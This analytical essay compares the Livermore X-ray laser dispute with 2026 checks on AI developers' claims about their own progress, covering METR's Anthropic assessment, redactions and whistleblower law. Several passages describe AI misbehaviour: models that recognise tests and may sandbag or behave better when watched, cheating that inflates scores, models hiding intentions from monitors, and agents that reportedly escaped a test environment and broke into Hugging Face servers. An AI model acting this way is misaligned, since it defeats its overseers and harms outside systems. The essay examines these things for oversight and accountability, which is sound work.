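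According to later accounts, GAO left out a statement that Ray Kidder, the laboratory's open critic, had submitted for the report. Kidder agreed with Woodruff and considered his attempted corrections "frank, objective and balanced". GAO printed no one else's statement in full either, so the omission was not unfair in itself. But Kidder was well qualified to judge, and the only scientist the published report names as supporting Woodruff on a technical point is Miller, who agreed that the laser was not ready for engineering.

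Critics also pointed out that Livermore hired one of GAO's three auditors in 1989. Hardman says the job came with a substantially higher salary, and he thinks the hiring partly confirmed suspicions of collusion. It would do so if the laboratory had discussed the job with the auditor before he finished the audit, but Hardman cites no evidence of that. The hiring did make it harder for GAO to persuade people who already doubted its independence.

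Representative John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired a House subcommittee on oversight and investigations, opened a wider inquiry. His staff visited Livermore in March 1989, and Hardman reports that they planned to interview 50 employees of the laboratory, the university and the Energy Department. They wanted to know whether Teller and Wood had oversold the laser and whether the laboratory had punished Woodruff. GAO had agreed to leave out the second question. The Scientist reported that Dingell's staff were also looking into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair.

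The inquiry soon became a dispute about access. Dingell's staff alleged that the university's lawyers had harassed employees before and during interviews and had threatened the investigators. Dingell complained to the Energy Department that it and the university had "attempted to thwart our inquiries". The university's lawyers answered with a 36-page denial, and their lead attorney, Alan Wagner, called the charges "totally unwarranted".

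Hardman treats the obstruction as established, but his account relies on Dingell's letter and the papers of the laboratory's critics. He also writes that the university's lawyers interviewed prospective witnesses before the subcommittee could. The lawyers may have had legitimate reasons, since a congressional inquiry could have legal consequences for the university and its staff. But investigators could put less trust in anything favourable witnesses said about the laboratory after meeting its lawyers.

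Dingell's inquiry was the only congressional inquiry to address both the accuracy of the claims and the treatment of the man who disputed them. Its outcome is unknown, since neither Hardman nor The Scientist reports one and no findings are known to have been published.

### What changed at the laboratory

At the university's request, Livermore planned a written policy on official and personal views. Nitze might have learned from such a policy that Teller was writing for himself, but not the more useful fact that the manager responsible for the laser disagreed. If Dacey and Foster were right that Teller had already made clear he was writing as an individual, the policy would have changed even less.

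In November 1988 Gardner announced that the university would appoint three liaison officers to monitor the laboratories more closely. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, listed their duties in the American Physical Society's newsletter. They included reviewing programmes, funding trends, personnel policies, security and drug testing. The list does not mention the accuracy of what the laboratories told the government, although the officers could perhaps have raised it when reviewing programmes.

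Paul Brown's suggestion addressed the problem more directly. He wanted more internal peer review of technical ideas that could affect national policy. Scientists would still be free to promote their ideas, and policymakers could look to the review for guidance. Nitze would then have had a review to compare with Teller's letter. But a review by Livermore's own staff might not have caught the measurement error, which many of them shared until the summer of 1985.

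### Did the laboratory mislead the government?

The answer depends on whether misleading someone has to be deliberate, and on whether Teller counts as the laboratory.

Livermore gave the government false information about its test results, including the figures in Wood's briefing to Casey. As far as anyone has shown, this was an honest error. It is not known whether the correction reached Casey.

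Teller's forecasts went beyond what the inquiries could check. He gave a date for Super-Excalibur when his laboratory's management had given none, and Batzel later told Congress that no data supported the desk-sized weapon. It is fair to say that Teller exaggerated. No inquiry found that he disbelieved what he wrote, and Batzel's description of him as a "technical optimist" suggests he was sincere.

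The charge against the laboratory's management is that it did not fully pass on an internal disagreement. Batzel knew that Woodruff, the manager in charge of the laser, thought Teller's weapon very unlikely, and he preferred that Nitze not receive this in writing. He did want Woodruff to tell Nitze in person, which is strong evidence that he did not mean to deceive Nitze. But GAO records no similar effort to inform McFarlane, who received a forecast from Teller, the laboratory's most famous scientist, and no word from management that Woodruff disagreed.

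It is still unknown whether any official made a worse decision as a result. Keyworth was sceptical by the middle of 1985, Nitze had heard from both sides by February, and nobody recorded what Casey thought. The best place to look for an effect is the $100 million that Abrahamson reportedly moved, but the papers that would show why he moved it are not public.

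## AI developers' reports on their own capabilities and the outside checks made on them

GAO compared two accounts from the same laboratory without checking the measurements behind them. In 2026 an outside evaluator got closer to the evidence at a frontier AI developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. This effect is called AI R&D acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, together with a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August.

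### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, at a level equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on computing power, headcount, AI use within the company, and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with gradeable answers). METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

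*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR used Anthropic's own scores for those models, so any error in them would have passed into METR's estimate, much as the uncalibrated reading at Livermore passed into Wood's briefing. METR could at least question the researchers who understood the scores.

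### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A composite index has no natural unit, so whether five points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as five points lower down depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone cannot establish a doubling.

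The figure also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Recent unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But outsiders cannot test those models, so they cannot repeat the most informative part of the calculation.

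Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them, and they relied on evidence that the public cannot see. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary left out the limit to well-specified tasks, although it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work. Nitze's note of his call with Teller omitted conditions in much the same way.

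METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

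Staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This seems hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, suggests how both figures could be right.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains researchers find. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better research has to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose compute and research each contributed half of the old rate of progress. To double that rate, research's contribution must rise from one half to one and a half times the old rate, a threefold increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research's contribution must increase roughly two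 to three times, allowing for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If research progress is proportional to √(L × K), where L is labour and K is computing power for experiments, and K does not speed up, then accelerating research by about two to three times requires about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times. This is compatible with the staff's figure of twelve, but the match only weakly confirms either figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and other reasonable assumptions would change Cotra's answer a lot.

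### The August report

Anthropic had published its own view on 14 August in a risk report, a document in which a developer assesses the dangers and capabilities of its models. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its main software.

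METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

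The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence accurately gave its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Batzel had defended Teller by pointing to the qualifiers in his letters, but Anthropic's most important qualifier appeared only in the nonpublic version. METR thought the public had heard too little about how fast Anthropic was progressing, whereas Woodruff's complaint was that officials had heard too much about what the laser could do.

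Anthropic had also lost some of its usual evidence. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer showed which was better. METR had a similar problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

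### What Anthropic redacted, and its reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended on the missing information. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

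Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

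The rationale for the redactions is plausible. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI do useful research, publishing them would help its rivals and might add to the acceleration it worries about. Secrecy also protects its business, and an outsider cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

The redacted material concerns the most consequential claims. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration, and Mowshowitz writes that it redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly unsure how to read it.

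METR's other recent checks lost less to redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) but removed nothing. These reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, not the data behind it, while the evaluators with the most access at Anthropic could publish the smallest share of their best evidence.

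### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

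Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. But METR measured against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. Progress could be twice the average pace and still fall short of twice the fastest.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. The announcement was the last in a quick series of self-reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the amendment's wording with the company's other statements.

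| Date in 2026 | Statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic: research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | Brinsa |
| Late September | Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5: a speed-up of at least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| First week of November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold | Cotra |
| 5 November | METR: progress on well-specified tasks is probably about twice as fast | METR |
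| 9 November | Anthropic: its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold | Zinner |

Zinner argues that the last two statements can both be true, because the statement of 9 November covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while that of 10 November rests on the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole. Anthropic wrote that it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. That is enough under a rule that counts expectations. But the announcement is therefore a forecast, like most of the statements Woodruff disputed, and an official who read only the document of 9 November would have formed nearly the opposite impression. METR's assessment may have hastened the decision,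 though Anthropic had already told investors that it was close.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's reports and METR's estimate both rely partly on test results. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility physicists did not have to consider with the X-ray laser.

If a model knows it is being tested, how much that undermines the result depends on what the test was for. Knowing about the test doesn't enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability, so awareness alone casts little doubt on a high capability score. A low score is less reliable, because the model might be holding back. Tests of good behaviour are the most vulnerable, since a model that recognises the test could behave well there and worse in ordinary use. Signs of awareness are weak evidence that it changed the model's behaviour, because a model that remarks in its reasoning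 that a situation looks artificial may still do what it would have done anyway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Earlier that year, METR (2026) raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence on how it behaved.

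Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a model's score without reflecting its ability. This method would become less reliable if models learned to hide their intentions from such a review. METR drew further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had built and tested the model, but those answers are also the developer's own report.

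### Earlier disagreements, and errors in both directions

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In an updated version of the review, METR (2026) noted that the February report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

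Part of METR's distrust of staff surveys came from its own research. In a trial it reported in 2025, experienced software developers felt faster when they used AI tools but took 19 per cent longer to finish their work. The tools have since improved so much that this figure is a poor guide to today's systems, but people may still misjudge their own speed. A researcher whose comments wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong suspected for similar reasons that Anthropic's survey figures were inflated. The heaviest users in that survey had reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold.

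Other evidence suggested that the company was being too modest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what that increase would imply if each line of code were as useful as before. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption about usefulness is a large one, because AI can easily write more code than a job needs. Even a doubling of researchers' output would not contradict what Anthropic wrote in August if the company meant the progress of its models, since by Cotra's reasoning progress rises much less than output does.

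Anthropic also found an error that had made it sound safer than it was. It disclosed in the August report that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that guard against misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons. It then raised its assessment of that risk.

METR's ability to catch such errors depends on what a developer agrees to show it. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also needs a company's goodwill to assess it again, though so far this has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic in public. METR's home page lists tests of the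 systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, but no assessment of research acceleration at any developer other than Anthropic.

When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it acknowledged that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Its access to Anthropic has grown a good deal since then. But an evaluator who works from a company's records can still miss what the company leaves out of them. The company's own staff are best placed to notice such omissions, but they need to feel safe enough to report them.

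## Dissent by staff of AI companies and the protection it has

Since 2024, employees of AI companies have taken their objections to executives, outside evaluators and the public. Some now have legal protection that Woodruff lacked, but it mainly covers reports of serious danger or lawbreaking. It gives little help to an employee who thinks a colleague has exaggerated what the technology can do.

### The exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

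When Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity unless he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI then released most former employees from such promises and said it would not take back their equity.

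A promise not to disparage a company covers accurate criticism too, so it could have stopped a former employee from publicly correcting an exaggerated claim, even if the correction revealed no secrets.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered concerns about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.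 OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline.

The signatories gave few details of what they had seen, a weakness that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out at the time. The agreements they complained about could explain this. But outsiders could not check a general charge of recklessness, any more than they could check Woodruff's unspecified charges.

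OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns later in 2024. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of that policy, and said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Staff judge a company by how it treats people who speak up as well as by its written policies.

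### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security protocols followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the start of the newspaper's article.

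Among the prominent cases of 2026, this one comes closest to internal technical dissent. The employees objected to something others could check, and their emails are better evidence of what they said beforehand than their memories would be. The executives' reported answer was about the schedule, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about the monitoring or thought speed mattered more.

OpenAI's own investigation partly supports the employees. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a technical report, published in August, in which the company acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. This does not show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the breach. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its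 new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches a future incident.

Congress learned of the warnings from the press. On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a letter with 11 sets of questions. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Whether the omission was misleading depends on what Casar had asked, but he had received the company's account without the staff's objections, as Nitze had when he first read Teller's letter.

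### The three researchers OpenAI fired

The House Democrats also asked about three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had fired around 1 October. OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

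The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him he had been speaking "too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni's and Wang's accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers and clearly side with the researchers.

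OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. An employer might reasonably be suspicious of this, but many people use the setting for privacy. Because of the setting, some evidence of what they shared may no longer exist. The researchers deny that they gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

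The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have fired the three for how they shared information, even if they shared it for the sake of safety. The important factual disagreement is whether the three broke the rules, and the public does not have the evidence to settle it.

In their public statements, the researchers do not dispute a specific claim about what an OpenAI model could do. The firings still matter for checking such claims, because outside evaluators learn a good deal from talking to staff. If employees think a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice. The firings could have had this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because the remaining staff do not know which conversations the company objected to.

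### Public warnings and policy appeals

Other well-known objections concerned what companies should do, or where the technology was heading. In February 2026 an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports both cases. Sayidali and colleagues add that the executive had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

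The most widely read warning came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was concerned that AI would escape human control, and lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, as Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports.

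"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026, was a policy appeal for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatures by the next day, including senior executives'. In a statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools. Calling the letter dissent makes little sense when employers supported it and an employee could sign it while accepting every figure their company had published.

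### Why the prominent cases are not about specific claims

No employee in these cases publicly said, as Woodruff did, that the company had told the government something technically incorrect about its progress. Such disputes may still be common inside companies, and some less prominent ones may have become public.

One possible explanation is that companies settle disputes internally. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding up their research, but nobody had to leak this, because METR interviewed them and reported their range of views.

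Confidentiality could also keep such disputes from becoming public. An employee would usually need unreleased data to refute a benchmark score or a forecast, so those with the best evidence against a claim may be the least free to use it. Coxon, by contrast, could warn about loss of control without revealing any such data.

Money may also discourage staff from speaking out. Those who own equity benefit when investors believe that progress is fast, and Kokotajlo's case shows how much money one person can have at stake. But employees may also stay silent because they think their company's claims are accurate, or because they consider exaggeration minor compared with the dangers they worry about. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons matters most.

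### The rules in late 2026

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most developed of the rules that specifically protect AI staff. It gives new rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53.

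Federal protection in the United States is still only a proposal. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the bill between its referral to a committee that month and June 2026, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals it was considering. In the European Union, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report that provider to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

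| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's own protection | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | In force |
| California's general law | Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | In force |
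| Federal bill | People who develop or deploy AI | "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations" | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior | In committee in June 2026 |
| EU tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office | Open; protection from retaliation due from 2 August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent such a report. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps a former employee who disputes the company's reason for a firing, but only if the law protected the original report. The safety executive's concerns about children and erotic content, for instance, would probably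 not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also does not list private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report. Korbak and Balesni may well have been covered employees, but the law would not have protected them for what they told METR or another outside group. It also does not explicitly protect going public. These provisions would therefore still allow a company to use an exit agreement like OpenAI's to stop a former employee from criticising it in a newspaper, as long as the agreement did not restrict protected reports to officials.

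Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. Every quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. LawAI notes that companies may be able to work out who made an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue.

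LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection unless they can persuade a court that they are employees. An advocate for broader rules complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had narrowed the rules to "only certain people" and certain threats.

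SB 53 could still change. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A US Justice Department task force targets the state's AI laws (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

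The EU's AI Office has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell a whistleblower what it has done about a report. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that until August 2026, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU's general protection against retaliation did not automatically apply.

### Would these rules have protected Woodruff?

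Suppose Woodruff ran a research programme at a large AI company in California today. A famous colleague has told a White House official that a new system will soon do far more than Woodruff thinks likely. No one has broken the law and no catastrophe is near, but Woodruff wants to send the official a correction.

SB 53 would probably not protect him. He might not be a covered employee, since he is in charge of progress rather than safety. The larger obstacle is that he wants to report an overly hopeful forecast, which does not in itself create a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious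 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Someone in Woodruff's position at an AI company could instead try to report a breach of SB 53. But the law bans only some false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether the company complies with its own safety framework. It does not cover a claim that a system will soon be very useful. California's general whistleblower law would not help either, because it protects reports of lawbreaking.

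The recipient would be less of a problem, because SB 53 allows reports to "a federal authority" without defining the term, and a White House official might well qualify. LawAI doubts that members of Congress qualify. If Woodruff's correction had concerned a protected subject, he could probably have sent it straight to the official, and the company could not lawfully have used a policy to stop him. It is less clear whether Batzel's stated preference that a letter not go out would count as a policy.

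The federal bill would probably not protect an employee who reported an exaggerated forecast, because such a forecast is not obviously either a security vulnerability or a violation. In Europe, the employee would need to show a breach of the AI Act. Even the "right to warn" letter asked companies to accept criticism related to risk, which would not clearly include a complaint that the technology was less capable than its promoters claimed.

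Woodruff would be in a much stronger position if the exaggeration concerned safety. Suppose the company had told the government that its monitoring would reliably stop an agent from escaping, and his own tests suggested otherwise. He could report this as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and he would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. However, SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so his report might not be protected if the company had made an honest and reasonable mistake.

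Claims about the speed of AI research are harder to classify. An employee who thought Anthropic's August 2026 statement understated the acceleration of its research could argue that it misrepresented how the company was applying its own safety threshold. An employee who thought the company had overstated the acceleration to impress investors would have a weaker case under SB 53, even if the error were the same size.

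From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports by covered employees under SB 53. The summary will be anonymous and will combine the reports, so it may not show which technical claims employees disputed. It will also leave out corrections like Woodruff's, because the law gives employees no protected way to make them.

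## Where a frontier AI developer differs from a classified weapons laboratory

Outsiders can check parts of an AI company's account in ways that were impossible with the X-ray laser, even if no employee corrects it. Anyone can try a released model, and an unhappy researcher can take a job with a competitor. But an AI company has secrets that no official is automatically entitled to see, and it may have reasons both to overstate and to understate its capabilities.

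### Secrecy

Livermore's test results were classified, and a scientist who gave them to someone without a clearance risked prosecution. Batzel could not legally have given a reporter the results of the Cottage test. An AI company relies mainly on trade secret law and on contracts with its staff. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime in the United States, but the company decides what to keep secret and can share it when it likes. Anthropic, for example, chose to let METR's evaluators see unpublished data.

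This makes a company's self-report easier for the public to check, at least when the company is willing. The report can be harder for a government investigator to check, because the company owns its unreleased results and the investigator needs either its consent or a legal power to demand them. Livermore's secrets belonged to the government, so officials with the right clearance and a reason to see them could ask for them. GAO's auditors read the laboratory's files and gave Representative Brown a secret briefing.

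California's SB 53 sets some limits on what a company can hide. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets a developer protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the safety documents it must publish. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The description might not tell a reader much more than GAO's phrase "in the foreseeable future" did. The five-year rule is more useful because it preserves the evidence for a later investigator with the power to ask for it.

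### Repeat testing

The public record shows at least eight X-ray laser tests between November 1980 and April 1987, and each required its own nuclear explosion. By contrast, anyone with an account can give a released AI model the same task a hundred times in an afternoon and publish the answers. If a company exaggerates what the model can do, its customers may find out within days. At Livermore, more than a year passed before anyone supplied the calibration that Maenchen had said was missing.

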